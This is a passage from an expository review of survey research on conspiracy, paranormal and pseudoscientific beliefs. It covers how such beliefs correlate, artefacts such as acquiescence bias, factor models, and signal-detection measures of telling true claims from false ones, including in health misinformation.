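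As for Goertzel's theory, Hagen sees nothing wrong with using one belief as evidence for another. Someone convinced that al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa should consider it more likely that al-Qaeda also carried out the September 11 attacks. The mistake would be to ignore the evidence about each case, and none of the three research teams measured whether people did. Sutton and Douglas, who worked on the Diana study, accepted in 2014 that nobody had shown that believers ignore this evidence. They pointed out that the same correlations could equally describe people who dismiss every theory without looking into it.

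Hagen thinks that much of the evidence for conspiracy theories about Kennedy and September 11 is good. The historical record does not support this, but his points about measurement don't depend on it. Despite those points, the correlations can still help in judging a person's other beliefs, because sensible reasoning from a false belief leads to mistakes. A man who wrongly concludes that his government staged the September 11 attacks has good reason, given that belief, to distrust its advice on vaccines, and he will be wrong about vaccines too.

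### How shared disbelief creates a correlation

A correlation between two theories can arise even if nobody believes both. Suppose 100 people rate two theories about Diana's death from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eighty accept that she died in an accident and give both theories a 1. Ten think the secret service murdered her, and they rate murder 5 and faked death 2. The last ten think she faked her death, and they rate faked death 5 and murder 2. Among the twenty who reject the official account, the correlation between the two ratings is −1. Across all 100 people, however, it is .38, because the other eighty gave both theories the lowest rating.

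van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested whether real answers follow this pattern. In four studies, 7,641 adults in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States rated 28 pairs of contradictory theories, on subjects from Hitler's suicide to the search for a cancer cure. They also indicated whether they believed the official account of each event. The pooled correlation between contradictory theories was .40, so the pattern that Wood and colleagues reported was real. Among people who believed the official account it was .43, since some of them strongly rejected both theories while others rejected both mildly. Among people who disbelieved the official account it was −.13, and it fell to −.25 when one theory implied that someone was dead and the other that the person was alive.

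Part of the negative correlation comes from the way the researchers divided people. Anyone who rejects the official account needs some other explanation, so those who doubt one alternative will lean towards another. Still, consistent people behave this way, which is the opposite of what the famous result seemed to show. There were exceptions, such as a positive correlation of .33 among Dutch respondents who rejected the official account of climate change, between the belief that it does not exist and the belief that it exists but has natural causes.

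Cruz, Miani and Lewandowsky disagree that the contradictions have disappeared. In *Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Are More Often Incoherent*, they reanalyzed eight studies with 8,590 participants, treating each pair of theories as claims that can both be false but cannot both be true. The probabilities a person gives the two theories must then add up to no more than 100%. Someone who is 70% sure that Diana was murdered and 60% sure that she faked her death exceeds this limit by 30 points. They measured how far each inconsistent pair of answers was from the nearest consistent pair, here 55% and 45%.

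People who were more inclined to believe conspiracy theories broke the rule more often and by larger margins. *Still Very Much Dead and Alive*, a longer account of the reanalysis, reports that about 40% of people high in this inclination endorsed at least one incompatible theory. This is compatible with the negative correlation that van Prooijen and colleagues found. If one person gives the two theories probabilities of 90% and 30%, and another gives them 40% and 80%, both are inconsistent because their ratings total more than 100%, but the person who rates the first theory higher rates the second lower.

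Some of the link between conspiracy belief and inconsistency follows from the definition, because a person who gives every theory a low probability cannot have a total above 100%. Hagen's objection also applies, since someone who ticks "agree" may only suspect that a theory is true. The surveys support the conclusion that many strong believers hold inconsistent views, but not that most of them think Diana is both dead and alive.

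Van Prooijen's team also raised a question about the correlation between beliefs in conspiracy theories that do not contradict one another. If much of it comes from people who firmly reject all the theories, it may be weaker among people who believe some. The general population would then consist of steady sceptics and a varied group of other people, and knowing that someone is not a steady sceptic would reveal little about which theories they accept.

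### Conspiracy mentality and belief in particular theories

Many psychologists explain the correlations by conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to explain events by secret plots. They measure it with statements that don't mention specific events. The most widely used questionnaire, the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale, has 15 statements on five themes: government wrongdoing, malevolent global groups, cover-ups of alien contact, threats to health and liberty, and control of information. Drinkwater, Dagnall and colleagues (2020) explain in *Psychometric assessment of the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale* that the wording is general because a list of particular theories depends on which ones the researcher chooses and which ones people in a given country and period have heard of.

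A drawback of general wording is that some of the statements are true. One is that the government has secretly employed people to assassinate others. A historian who knows about the CIA's plots to kill Fidel Castro would have to agree with it.

Researchers disagree about whether conspiracy mentality is a single trait. The questionnaire's developers found five factors, but a team using an American sample proposed two, and another in Tehran found three. Drinkwater and colleagues tested these versions on British samples of 794 and 418 people. Five related factors fitted best, but they overlapped so much that the team still recommended a single total score. In *Do Conspiracy Beliefs Form a Belief System?*, Enders, Uscinski and colleagues analysed answers about 27 particular theories from two national surveys in the United States and found several dimensions with subgroups inside them. They warned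 that conclusions about conspiracy believers depend on which theories a survey includes. The disagreement is partly due to wording, because vague statements about powerful people keeping secrets resemble one another and so correlate more strongly than specific claims about vaccines or flying saucers.

It is harder to tell whether conspiracy mentality causes belief in particular theories or only summarises those beliefs, as "general health" summarises a person's symptoms. The Red Bull study suggests that it is a real disposition, since people's existing beliefs predicted their reaction to a new theory. Bale (2026) observes in *Investigating the Stability of Conspiracy Mentality versus Specific Conspiracy Belief* that researchers often treat the disposition and the particular beliefs as interchangeable, although theoretical accounts suggest that they differ in scope and in stability over time.

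Belief in a particular conspiracy theory and general conspiracy mentality may each influence the other. Granados Samayoa, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Is there anything good about conspiracy beliefs?*, cite evidence that believing conspiracy theories about COVID-19 can later increase a person's general conspiracy mentality. They also describe research from the pandemic in which people who had suffered more economic hardship were more likely to believe these theories, even if their conspiracy mentality was relatively low. A waiter who lost his job in 2020 and decided that officials had exaggerated the virus may therefore hold no other conspiracy theory, and his belief is better evidence of the hardship he experienced than of his general judgement.

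### How many people believe everything

Many mixtures of people can produce the same correlation. To tell these mixtures apart, some researchers use latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups respondents with similar patterns of answers. If conspiracy beliefs are mostly separate, some groups should believe in alien cover-ups but otherwise trust the government, and others should show the reverse pattern. If there is a general mindset, the groups should differ mainly in their overall level of belief.

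*A Uniform Conspiracy Mindset or Differentiated Reactions to Specific Conspiracy Beliefs?* (Frenken and Imhoff, 2021) applied the method in five studies and found groups that differed in overall level of belief and hardly overlapped. The group with the strongest belief tended to be the smallest. *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* (Karlsson, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with the generic questionnaire and 430 Swedish adults and high-school students. The table gives the average answers on three of the questionnaire's themes, from 1 (definitely not true) through 3 (not sure) to 5 (definitely true).

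| Group | Share of sample | Government wrongdoing | Alien cover-up | Control of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest belief | 38% | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.82 |
| Second lowest | 29% | 2.36 | 1.70 | 2.97 |
| Second highest | 24% | 3.39 | 2.66 | 3.95 |
| Highest belief | 9% | 4.43 | 3.10 | 4.71 |

Only about one participant in eleven came close to believing everything, and even this group was on average undecided about aliens. The share is probably smaller in the general population, because Karlsson and colleagues recruited some participants from social media groups interested in subjects such as alternative medicine and opposition to vaccines.

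Four groups that differ only in level of belief aren't evidence of four kinds of people, because one would expect the same result if the researchers had cut a continuous range into slices. Karlsson's team also rejected any solution with a group smaller than 5% of the sample, which would miss a small group who believed only in alien cover-ups.

When surveys ask about particular events, people commonly doubt some official accounts and accept others. In the first British study by van Prooijen's team, 413 of 796 participants rejected the official account that the financier Jeffrey Epstein killed himself in jail, but only 61 rejected the official account of climate change. So at least 352 of the 413 who doubted Epstein's suicide, or 85%, accepted the official account of climate change.

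One way to think about such differences is Frenken and Imhoff's model, in which a person's agreement with a theory depends on both their conspiracy mentality and the theory's "difficulty", or how hard it is to accept. Half the participants doubted Epstein's suicide, so doing so took little conspiracy mentality, while denying climate change took more. On this view, we learn more about people from their belief in a rare conspiracy theory than from their belief in a popular one. Goertzel's results fit this, since belief in the Kennedy theory predicted other beliefs poorly, while belief in the AIDS theories predicted some of them well.

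### Correlations produced by the questions

However, some respondents tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, a habit known as acquiescence. When beliefs are rare, a few such respondents can make two unrelated ones appear to go together.

Suppose 10,000 people see two unrelated statements, and 500 of them, or 5%, agree with everything. Each of the other 9,500 has a 10% chance of believing either statement, and the two chances are independent. Among these honest respondents, 950 believe the first statement, 950 believe the second and 95 believe both. Adding the 500 who always agree gives 1,450 believers in each statement and 595 in both. The correlation follows from these shares:

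*r* = (.0595 − .145²) / (.145 × .855) ≈ .31

Here .0595 is the share who agree with both statements, and .145 is the share who agree with each. The result is slightly higher than the average in Goertzel's survey, although the two beliefs have nothing to do with each other. Of the people who accept the first statement, 41% also accept the second, compared with 14.5% of the whole sample.

Acquiescence is most misleading for rare beliefs, which otherwise seem the most informative. If the honest respondents had a 40% chance of believing each statement instead of 10%, the same 500 people would create a correlation of only .07. In Goertzel's survey, the theories about AIDS and drugs were the least popular and had the highest correlations with one another.

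Researchers can reduce the problem by reversing some statements. If the second statement in the example were reversed, a person who agrees with everything would count as believing the first theory and rejecting the second, and the correlation between the two theories would be about −.04 instead of .31. Wood and colleagues included a reversed statement in their questionnaire, that Diana's death was an accident. Acquiescence could not have produced its correlation of −.75 with the rogue cell theory. The reversed statement also correlated negatively with the rest of the scale, which covered subjects such as the moon landing and global warming, although they gave exact figures only for theories about Diana.

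Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured this effect by randomly giving respondents either a political claim that was conspiratorial or false, or its opposite. People who agreed with everything would therefore look credulous in one group and well informed in the other. For some beliefs, the usual wording increased the apparent number of believers by more than half. If 15% of people seem to hold such a belief, the true figure may be about 10%.

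Some people who agree with everything may not be reading the questions. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a critique of Hill and Roberts, traced one relationship in their data to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. Attention checks did not fully solve the problem. A paid panel with a few percent of such respondents would closely resemble the worked example.

Reluctance to admit a belief can also create a correlation. Suppose 20% of people hold each of two unrelated beliefs, but half the population hides any belief that might seem foolish. Only people in the other half will admit to either belief, so the answers to the two questions will correlate at about .11.

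Hill and Roberts studied how many people hold each belief, not how strongly the beliefs correlate. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* reports clearer evidence that agree-or-disagree questions inflate the number of believers than evidence about how they affect a questionnaire's correlations with other measures. Goertzel's survey allows a rough check of whether the format raises correlations between beliefs. The Kennedy question asked people to choose between a conspiracy and a lone gunman, so those who tend to agree had no single statement to agree with. It correlated at .15 on average with the other nine theories, which correlated at .31 with one another. The format cannot be the only reason for this difference, because the flying saucer theory, which used the ordinary true-or-false format, averaged just .16.

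Some of the errors make the link look weaker than it is, because single questions have low reliability. But if the correlation between beliefs in two conspiracy theories on different subjects is between .15 and .28, a person who believes one more than most people do has a 55% to 59% chance of believing the other more than most.

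## Surveys across paranormal, pseudoscientific, religious and conspiracy beliefs

A general suspicion of powerful people could link belief in different conspiracy theories without affecting a person's other beliefs. A general tendency to hold unfounded beliefs should also link claims that share no theme, such as that ghosts exist, that magnets cure pain and that bankers planned a financial crash. Several research teams have tested this by asking the same people about many kinds of claim.

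### Six measures of unfounded belief

Lobato, Mendoza and colleagues (2014), in *Examining The Relationship Between Conspiracy Theories, Paranormal Beliefs, And Pseudoscience Acceptance*, surveyed people at a university about 37 claims. Paranormal belief correlated at .52 with belief in conspiracy theories and at .36 with belief in pseudoscience, while belief in conspiracy theories and belief in pseudoscience correlated at .49. Lobato and Zimmerman, in *Belief in the unbelievable*, gave a similar survey to 420 people and again found that the other kinds of belief predicted belief in pseudoscience.

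Some claims fit more than one domain. Lobato's team classed the idea that a full moon makes people behave strangely as paranormal, but it is also a mistaken theory of psychology. Such overlap can make two domains look more closely linked than they are.

Bensley and colleagues gave 286 introductory psychology students, most in their first year, a separate test for each kind of claim. In one, the students chose the truer statement from each of 40 pairs, made up of a common misconception about psychology and a research finding. In others, they rated how well research supports various therapies and how scientific various fields are, including astrology and phrenology (reading character from the shape of the skull). They also answered questions about the paranormal and rated 30 conspiracy theories.

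Ten of the conspiracy theories were real, such as the CIA's mind-control experiments with LSD on Americans who had not consented. The researchers made up the other ten, including one in which international bankers secretly caused the crash of 2008 so they could buy assets cheaply. The table shows the correlations between the six measures of unfounded belief.

| | Psychological misconceptions | Poorly supported therapies | Pseudoscientific fields | Paranormal | False conspiracies |
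|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly supported therapies | .18 | | | | |
| Pseudoscientific fields | .22 | .21 | | | |
| Paranormal | .37 | .26 | .23 | | |
| False conspiracies | .28 | .21 | .22 | .53 | |
| Invented conspiracies | .27 | .18 | .17 | .50 | .86 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. The two conspiracy measures correlate at .86, and the other fourteen correlations average .27, which corresponds to a 59% chance that someone above the median on one measure is also above the median on another. The measures in the first three columns all concern science, but they correlate with one another at only .18 to .22, no more strongly than with belief in false conspiracy theories. Students who thought phrenology was a science were only slightly more likely than others to overrate a dubious therapy.

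Low reliability hides part of these links. The correction is:

true correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

The misconceptions test had a reliability of only .50 and the paranormal questionnaire .83, and correcting for this raises their correlation from .37 to about .57. The test about therapies and the test about scientific fields were more reliable (.82 and .77), and the correction raises their correlation only from .21 to .26, so these two kinds of mistake are still weakly related.

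The misconceptions test is also useful because each question requires a choice between two statements, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, cannot inflate its scores. The scores still correlated at .27 to .37 with paranormal and conspiracy beliefs, so acquiescence alone does not explain those links.

Training can itself produce correlations. In a 2014 study that included more advanced students, the same team had found correlations of about .5 between misconceptions and the two measures of pseudoscience, more than twice the later figures. Part of the difference comes from a more reliable misconceptions test. But final-year and graduate students also recognised dubious therapies better than beginners did, and their courses had probably corrected some of their misconceptions too. In a group that mixes beginners with graduates, scores on different psychology tests will correlate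 because a psychology degree improves them all, whether or not it improves judgement elsewhere.

Students who accepted false conspiracy theories also tended to accept real ones, with a correlation of .45. The correlation between the false and invented theories was about twice as high, although the researchers had based all three sets on the same themes. Something besides suspicion must have influenced the ratings of the real conspiracies, most likely knowledge. Among students with similar overall levels of conspiracy belief, those who accepted more of the real conspiracies tended to accept fewer unfounded claims about science and the paranormal.

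Half the students answered a general questionnaire about secret plots before rating the theories, and half answered it afterwards. Those who answered it first rated the false theories higher (27.3 against 25.2, on a scale from 10 to 50) and the real ones lower (32.4 against 34.9). The researchers consider this finding provisional until others repeat it. If it holds, question order affects how well people appear to separate real plots from false ones.

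A factor analysis of the six measures produced two factors, one for conspiracy theories and one for claims about science and the paranormal. The two correlated at .61, or .50 without the paranormal questionnaire. Bensley's team suggested that the science factor mainly reflects missing knowledge, while conspiracy beliefs come more from suspicious thinking. In support, they noted that the students chose the misconception in 54% of the pairs, slightly more often than chance. People who haven't yet studied a subject rely mostly on common sense, which leads to the wrong answers on this test.

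### Psychic powers and lucky numbers

Beliefs grouped under the label "paranormal" vary in how strongly they correlate with belief in conspiracy theories. In *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures*, Bruder, Haffke and colleagues (2013) analysed answers from 120 students at a British university. They measured conspiracy mentality with five general statements, such as that secret organisations greatly influence political decisions. Conspiracy mentality correlated at .48 with belief in psychic powers, .42 with belief in spirits and .39 with belief in witchcraft, but only at .25 with religious belief and .17 with superstition.

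The correlation with superstition was not statistically significant, but the sample was small and the data are compatible with any true value between about zero and .34, so they do not rule out a link. The link with psychic powers is clearly stronger. This may be because a person can avoid walking under ladders out of habit, without disagreeing with anyone, while someone who is sure that telepathy works has to explain why scientists deny it and could do so by believing in a cover-up.

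Some claims also belong to both domains. Belief in psychic powers predicted belief in an alien-contact cover-up and a faked moon landing better than conspiracy mentality did. To check how far such overlaps explain the general pattern, Bensley's team separated conspiracy theories that involve pseudoscience from those that mention only governments and powerful groups. Paranormal belief correlated at .48 with the pseudoscientific theories and at .40 with the political ones, so most of the link remains when the subjects do not overlap.

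A larger study found a similar link in the general public. Müller and Hartmann (2023), in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, tested 723 people whom psychology students in Bern recruited among their friends and relatives. Paranormal belief correlated at .55 with conspiracy mentality and at .47 with belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Someone above the median in paranormal belief thus had about a 69% chance of being above the median in conspiracy mentality and about a 66% chance of being above it in COVID-19 conspiracy belief.

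Suspicion of the government, however, may not be linked to paranormal belief. Grigoryev and Gallyamova (2023), in *Social Worldviews Predict the General Factor of Paranormal and Generic Conspiracist Beliefs*, surveyed 228 Russians recruited through advertisements on a social network. Every type of paranormal belief correlated with every type of conspiracy belief, at between .16 and .54, except the belief that governments secretly harm their own citizens, which had the highest average rating of the conspiracy beliefs. This may be because the country's history gives Russians evidence for suspecting their government.

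Paranormal beliefs are also common, which limits how much we can infer about a person from one of them. Hoogeveen, Borsboom and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands*, asked a representative sample of 2,534 people about 28 paranormal phenomena. For most phenomena, 10% to 20% of respondents were believers, but 55.6% believed in at least one with considerable certainty. Belief in a specific phenomenon, such as clairvoyance, therefore distinguishes a Dutch person somewhat more than belief in at least one, which most respondents reported.

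### How many factors

Whether researchers find one general factor depends partly on how many domains they compare. In *An examination of the underlying dimensional structure of three domains*, Rizeq, Flora and Toplak (2020) studied paranormal beliefs, conspiracy beliefs and anti-science attitudes among 321 Canadian undergraduates. The best model had three correlated factors, one for each domain, with four narrower factors within the paranormal one (psychic powers, superstition, spiritualism and foreseeing the future).

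Three domains are too few to test for a general factor, so this is not evidence against one. They yield only three correlations, and a general factor can have a different strength in each domain, so its three strengths can be adjusted to match almost any three positive correlations perfectly. For example, strengths of .62 in paranormal belief, .84 in conspiracy belief and .58 in pseudoscience, multiplied in pairs, give .52, .49 and .36, the correlations that Lobato's team found. Five domains yield ten correlations, but a general factor has only five strengths to adjust, so it can fail to fit.

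Gallyamova, Komyaginskaya and Grigoryev (2026), in *Beneath the surface of unfounded belief systems*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,268 Russians on five domains: conspiracy, paranormal, pseudoscientific and religious beliefs, and belief in sentences that sound profound but mean nothing. They had decided in advance to test a bifactor model, in which a general factor and separate domain factors each affect answers directly. It fitted better than models with a single factor, five correlated factors, or a general factor that affects answers only through the domains. The general factor accounted for about half of the common variance.

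This is the strongest evidence so far for a general factor, because of its sample and its range of subjects. It still doesn't show that the factor is a cause, since bifactor models can also fit traits that influence one another directly. Results can also depend on the method of analysis. Hoogeveen and colleagues asked four teams of specialists to analyse the Dutch data on paranormal beliefs. The four groups of beliefs identified in a 1985 survey fitted the data adequately, but the teams that used network methods found five groups and evidence against strong connections within most of them.

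### What half of the common variance means

Common variance is the part of the variation in people's answers that the factors explain. It excludes chance and anything specific to a single question. If the general factor explains half of it, the domain factors explain the other half. This does not mean that one belief predicts half the variation in another.

Suppose the general factor accounts for 30% of the variation in answers to each question, and the domain factor for another 30%. The remaining 40% is specific to the question or due to chance. Answers to two questions from different domains then correlate at .30, so a person above the median on a question about ghosts has a 60% chance of being above the median on one about vaccines. For two questions from the same domain, the correlation is .60 and the chance is 70%.

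Whole questionnaires predict better than single questions because the peculiarities of individual questions tend to cancel out. In a very long questionnaire, only the general and domain parts of the score remain, in equal amounts. Scores from two domains would then correlate at .5, giving a 67% chance. Longer questionnaires could not improve on this, because the rest of each score depends on a domain factor unrelated to the other domain.

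Knowing a person's scores in more domains improves the prediction a little. A researcher who knew someone's exact scores in four domains would have about a 72% chance of correctly guessing whether that person falls in the upper or lower half of the population in the fifth. Measuring the general factor perfectly would raise the chance to 75%. These figures assume that the general factor is equally strong in every domain. Paranormal and conspiracy beliefs seem to be more closely related than this assumption implies, since Grigoryev and Gallyamova estimated a correlation of .61 between them after correcting for unreliable measurement.

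Gallyamova's team also noted that an ordinary questionnaire about the paranormal measures the general factor and the paranormal factor together. If people who score high on it also trust their intuitions, researchers cannot tell from the questionnaire alone whether trust in intuition is related to paranormal belief in particular or to unfounded beliefs of every kind.

### What goes with the general factor

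In the 2026 study, the traits most closely related to the general factor were intuitive thinking, the belief that the world is just, and ontological confusion. Ontological confusion means mixing up basic categories, for example by attributing minds to things that have none. Researchers measure it by asking people whether statements such as "When summer is warm, flowers want to bloom" are literally true. Rizeq and colleagues found that cognitive ability, cognitive reflection, actively open-minded thinking and ontological confusion were all related to unfounded beliefs. When they analyzed all four traits together, only ontological confusion and actively open-minded thinking independently predicted these beliefs.

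Ontological confusion may predict unfounded beliefs partly because it is itself an unfounded belief. A person who says that flowers literally want to bloom already believes something close to the paranormal. In *Ontological confusion reconsidered*, Komyaginskaya, Gallyamova and colleagues (2025) criticised the existing questionnaires as conceptually ambiguous and proposed a new one.

In Grigoryev and Gallyamova's smaller survey, the general factor was also related to people's views of society. People scored higher on it if they saw the world as dangerous, and also if they thought that people generally get what they deserve. Together these two views accounted for 26% of the variation in the general factor, even though people who held one were less likely to hold the other. The researchers suggest that unfounded beliefs help people cope with threat and uncertainty. If so, two people may have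 similar scores for different reasons, one because life frightens them and the other because they trust that a hidden order will put things right.

Other traits are related to only some unfounded beliefs. In the same survey, people who saw life as a ruthless competition were more inclined to believe in conspiracies (correlation .21) and less inclined to believe in the paranormal (−.21). *Individual differences in epistemically suspect beliefs* (two studies, of 263 and 397 people) reports that analytic thinking, religious faith and political liberalism all predicted various unfounded beliefs. How much people were swayed by whether an argument's conclusion was believable predicted mainly pseudoscientific beliefs.

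Religion is the hardest domain to interpret. Questionnaires about the paranormal often include traditional religious beliefs, such as belief in God, alongside belief in witches, and religious readers may object to this grouping. In the British sample, religious belief correlated at .56 with belief in spirits and .47 with belief in psychic powers, but only .30 with superstition. People learn their religion mostly from their families, whether or not it is true, so its correlations with other beliefs may partly reflect which families also talk about spirits.

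### How much the proposed causes can explain

Researchers have proposed that people hold many unfounded beliefs because they distrust others, see patterns in noise, learn the beliefs from the same communities or fail to check their intuitions. Surveys taken once cannot show whether one of these factors causes the beliefs or results from them, but they can show whether it is related to the beliefs strongly enough to explain why they occur together.

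If a trait is the only link between two beliefs, the correlation between the beliefs equals the product of the trait's correlations with each. To produce the correlation of .55 that Müller and Hartmann found, a single trait would have to correlate at about .74 with both paranormal belief and conspiracy mentality. The table applies this rule to five measured traits.

| Trait | Correlation with paranormal belief | Correlation with conspiracy belief | Correlation the trait could produce | Observed correlation |
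|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paranoid suspicion (Bruder and colleagues) | .43 | .45 | .19 | .46 |
| Dangerous view of the world (Grigoryev and Gallyamova) | .21 | .39 | .08 | about .5 |
| Less education (Müller and Hartmann) | .22 | .29 | .06 | .55 |
| Being a woman (Müller and Hartmann) | .33 | .14 | .05 | .55 |
| Competitive view of the world (Grigoryev and Gallyamova) | −.21 | .21 | −.04 | about .5 |

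Controlling for education would lower the correlation between paranormal belief and conspiracy mentality in the Swiss sample only from .55 to about .52.

In *Epistemic Rationality*, Ståhl and van Prooijen gave 343 Americans problems with tempting wrong answers and asked how important it was to them to base their beliefs on logic and evidence. Among people who valued logic and evidence, those who solved more problems believed less in the paranormal and in conspiracy theories. There was no clear relationship among the other participants. A second study found the same pattern for paranormal belief but not for conspiracy theories, and suggested that general cognitive ability mattered rather than a habit of reflection.

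In the first study, reflection, the value placed on evidence and the combination of the two accounted for about 13% of the differences in paranormal belief and 14% of those in conspiracy belief. By the same kind of calculation, these factors could produce a correlation of at most about .13 between the two kinds of belief. Better measures would raise this figure somewhat, but reflection is probably a minor part of the explanation. People who valued evidence scored higher on conspiracy mentality, especially if they did badly on the trick problems, apparently because some of them put their effort into finding evidence of plots.

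**Distrust.** Paranoid suspicion explains about two-fifths of the correlation in the British sample, more than any other trait in the table. But the paranoia questions cover fears that other people pose a threat, so they partly overlap with the questions about conspiracies. The sample was also small, and acquiescence may have inflated all three scores. Distrust of the authorities in particular does not seem to be the common cause, because belief in government wrongdoing was unrelated to the general factor in Grigoryev and Gallyamova's survey. It could still explain why people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others.

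**Seeing patterns in noise.** Müller and Hartmann showed each participant 200 grainy images, some of which contained a hidden face or house. People with stronger paranormal beliefs more often reported a picture that was not there (a false alarm). They did not miss fewer of the real pictures, which suggests that they were not just more willing to say yes. But the difference was small. Someone one standard deviation higher in paranormal belief would have a false alarm rate of about 24% rather than 22%. Conspiracy beliefs were related to false alarms only when three-quarters of the images contained a real picture. A link this weak cannot produce a correlation of .55. However, the experiment tested visual perception, and people who see false patterns in the news may not see them in grainy images.

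**Shared communities.** Frigo and Rogers, in *Investigating the factorial structure of widespread false beliefs*, surveyed 500 online participants about matters of fact in many fields. They used factor analysis to find which false beliefs occurred together, grouped people with similar sets of beliefs, and tested whether people's backgrounds and media use predicted these sets. They concluded that some false beliefs may arise and persist merely because people encounter certain opinions together in their social lives.

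Family may also influence these beliefs. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite research in which the best predictor of being religious was having seen others, mainly parents and close contacts, act on their faith. They therefore expected people whose parents had visited paranormal fairs, held séances or talked about paranormal encounters to be more likely to believe in the paranormal. Adults' memories are imperfect evidence for this, since believers may recall such events better than sceptics do. Grimes (2023), in *Exposure to Credibility-Enhancing Displays Predicts Adoption of Conspiracy Beliefs*, reported that people who had seen others act on conspiracy theories were more likely to adopt them.

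Borrowing cannot easily explain how people react to claims they have never heard before, such as the Red Bull theory. Among Bensley's students, belief in invented conspiracy theories correlated at .50 with paranormal belief, and in the Russian study, belief in meaningless but profound-sounding sentences fitted the general factor. These results suggest that people differ in how readily they accept unfamiliar claims. They may still learn that readiness from their communities, since someone who grows up among people who admire mysterious language may learn to admire new examples of it.

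## Tests of telling true claims from false ones

A person who doubts everything will score well on a belief survey made up only of unfounded claims. To find out who can tell true claims from false ones, researchers have to mix the two and ask people to judge each claim.

### Truth sensitivity and the acceptance threshold

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each judge 100 true claims and 100 false ones. Anna accepts 80 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones, Ben accepts 60 and 40, and Carla accepts 22 and 10. On a survey of only the false claims, Carla would score far better than the other two, and Anna and Ben would tie. But Anna is a better judge than Ben, because she accepts 20 more true claims and no more false ones.

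Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates two reasons why people accept false claims. It assumes that a person finds each claim more or less plausible and accepts those that seem plausible enough. True claims seem more plausible on average, but some false claims seem more plausible than some true ones.

Truth sensitivity, written *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average plausibility of true claims and that of false ones. The acceptance threshold, written *c*, is how plausible a claim must seem before the person calls it true, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. The formulas are:

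*d*′ = z(H) − z(F)

*c* = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true claims the person accepts, and F is the share of false claims they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 40% becomes −0.25 and 80% becomes 0.84.

The formulas for *d*′ and *c* come from treating the plausibility of true and false claims as two overlapping bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, centered at +*d*′/2 for true claims and −*d*′/2 for false ones. The share of true claims above the threshold *c* then has a z-value of *d*′/2 − *c*, and the share of false claims above it has a z-value of −*d*′/2 − *c*. Subtracting the second z-value from the first gives *d*′, and adding them gives −2*c*.

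| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Truth sensitivity (*d*′) | Acceptance threshold (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Ben | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Carla | 22% | 10% | 0.51 | 1.03 |

Carla is no better than Ben at telling true claims from false ones. She believes fewer falsehoods only because she believes less of everything.

A high threshold for accepting claims is not always better, because most of the claims people meet outside the laboratory are true. If 95 of every 100 were true, Anna would accept 76 truths and 2 falsehoods. Carla would accept 21 truths and, on average, half a falsehood, so she would miss 55 more truths than Anna to avoid one or two falsehoods.

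The method assumes that the plausibility of true claims varies as much as that of false ones, which yes-or-no answers cannot confirm. Suppose plausibility has a standard deviation of 1 for false claims and 1.5 for true claims, and true claims are 1 point more plausible on average. Two people agree on how plausible each claim is, but one accepts any claim at least 0.5 points above the average false claim, while the other requires 2 points. Their measured sensitivities would be 0.83 and 1.33, so the more cautious person would wrongly appear better at telling true claims from false ones.

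Truth sensitivity also depends on knowledge of the subject, so a high score in one domain is not by itself evidence of a general ability. To show one, researchers would need to find that the same people score high in largely unrelated domains.

### Statins, cancer and the HPV vaccine

Scherer, McPhetres and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is Susceptible to Online Health Misinformation?*, came close to this design. They asked 923 American adults aged 40 to 80 to rate 24 Facebook and Twitter posts from 1 (completely false) to 4 (completely true). Eight posts were about statins, which lower cholesterol, eight were about cancer treatment, and eight were about the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. The doctors on the team had agreed that half the posts on each topic were true or mostly true and the other half false or mostly false. Two of the false claims were that dandelion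 root cures cancer and that red yeast rice lowers cholesterol as well as a statin does.

People who believed false posts on one topic tended to believe them on the others, with correlations of .70 to .71. Someone whose belief in false vaccine posts was above the median had about a 75% chance of also being above the median for false statin posts. Ratings of true posts also correlated across topics, at .55 to .57.

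Within each topic, however, ratings of true posts were almost unrelated to ratings of false ones (correlations between −.10 and .04). The correlation would be strongly positive if people differed only in how readily they accept any post, and strongly negative if they differed only in how well they tell true posts from false ones. If people differ in both respects and the two effects cancel out, the correlation would be near zero.

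These figures allow a rough estimate of how well skill on one topic carried over to another. A person's skill on a topic can be scored as their average rating of the true posts minus their average rating of the false ones. If ratings of true and false posts are unrelated across topics, as they nearly are within topics, and all the ratings vary equally, the skill scores for two topics correlate at .63, the average of .70 and .56. Using the actual spread of the ratings hardly changes this. Someone above the median in skill on one topic would have about a 72% chance of being above it on another. This link is much stronger than most of those between different kinds of unfounded belief.

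But all three topics are medical, and many of the false posts promoted unproven alternative treatments or attacked standard ones. A man who distrusts doctors because a hospital once treated him badly would make the same mistake on all three topics, but might still judge claims about history or economics well.

The predictors of belief in the false posts support this reading. The strongest was a favourable attitude to alternative medicine. Less education, lower health literacy (skill at understanding medical information) and distrust of the health care system also predicted belief on every topic. Together these four accounted for 19% of the variation in belief, and all the other measures added 8%. Cognitive reflection was linked to less belief on each topic (correlations of −.16 to −.26), but it no longer predicted belief in the posts about statins once Scherer's team controlled for the other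 measures.

Statin users were less likely than others to believe false posts about statins, but with the other measures controlled for, they were hardly better at rejecting false posts about cancer or the vaccine. Their doctors may have explained the drug to them, or they may have preferred not to believe that their own pills were harmful.

### The Misinformation Susceptibility Test

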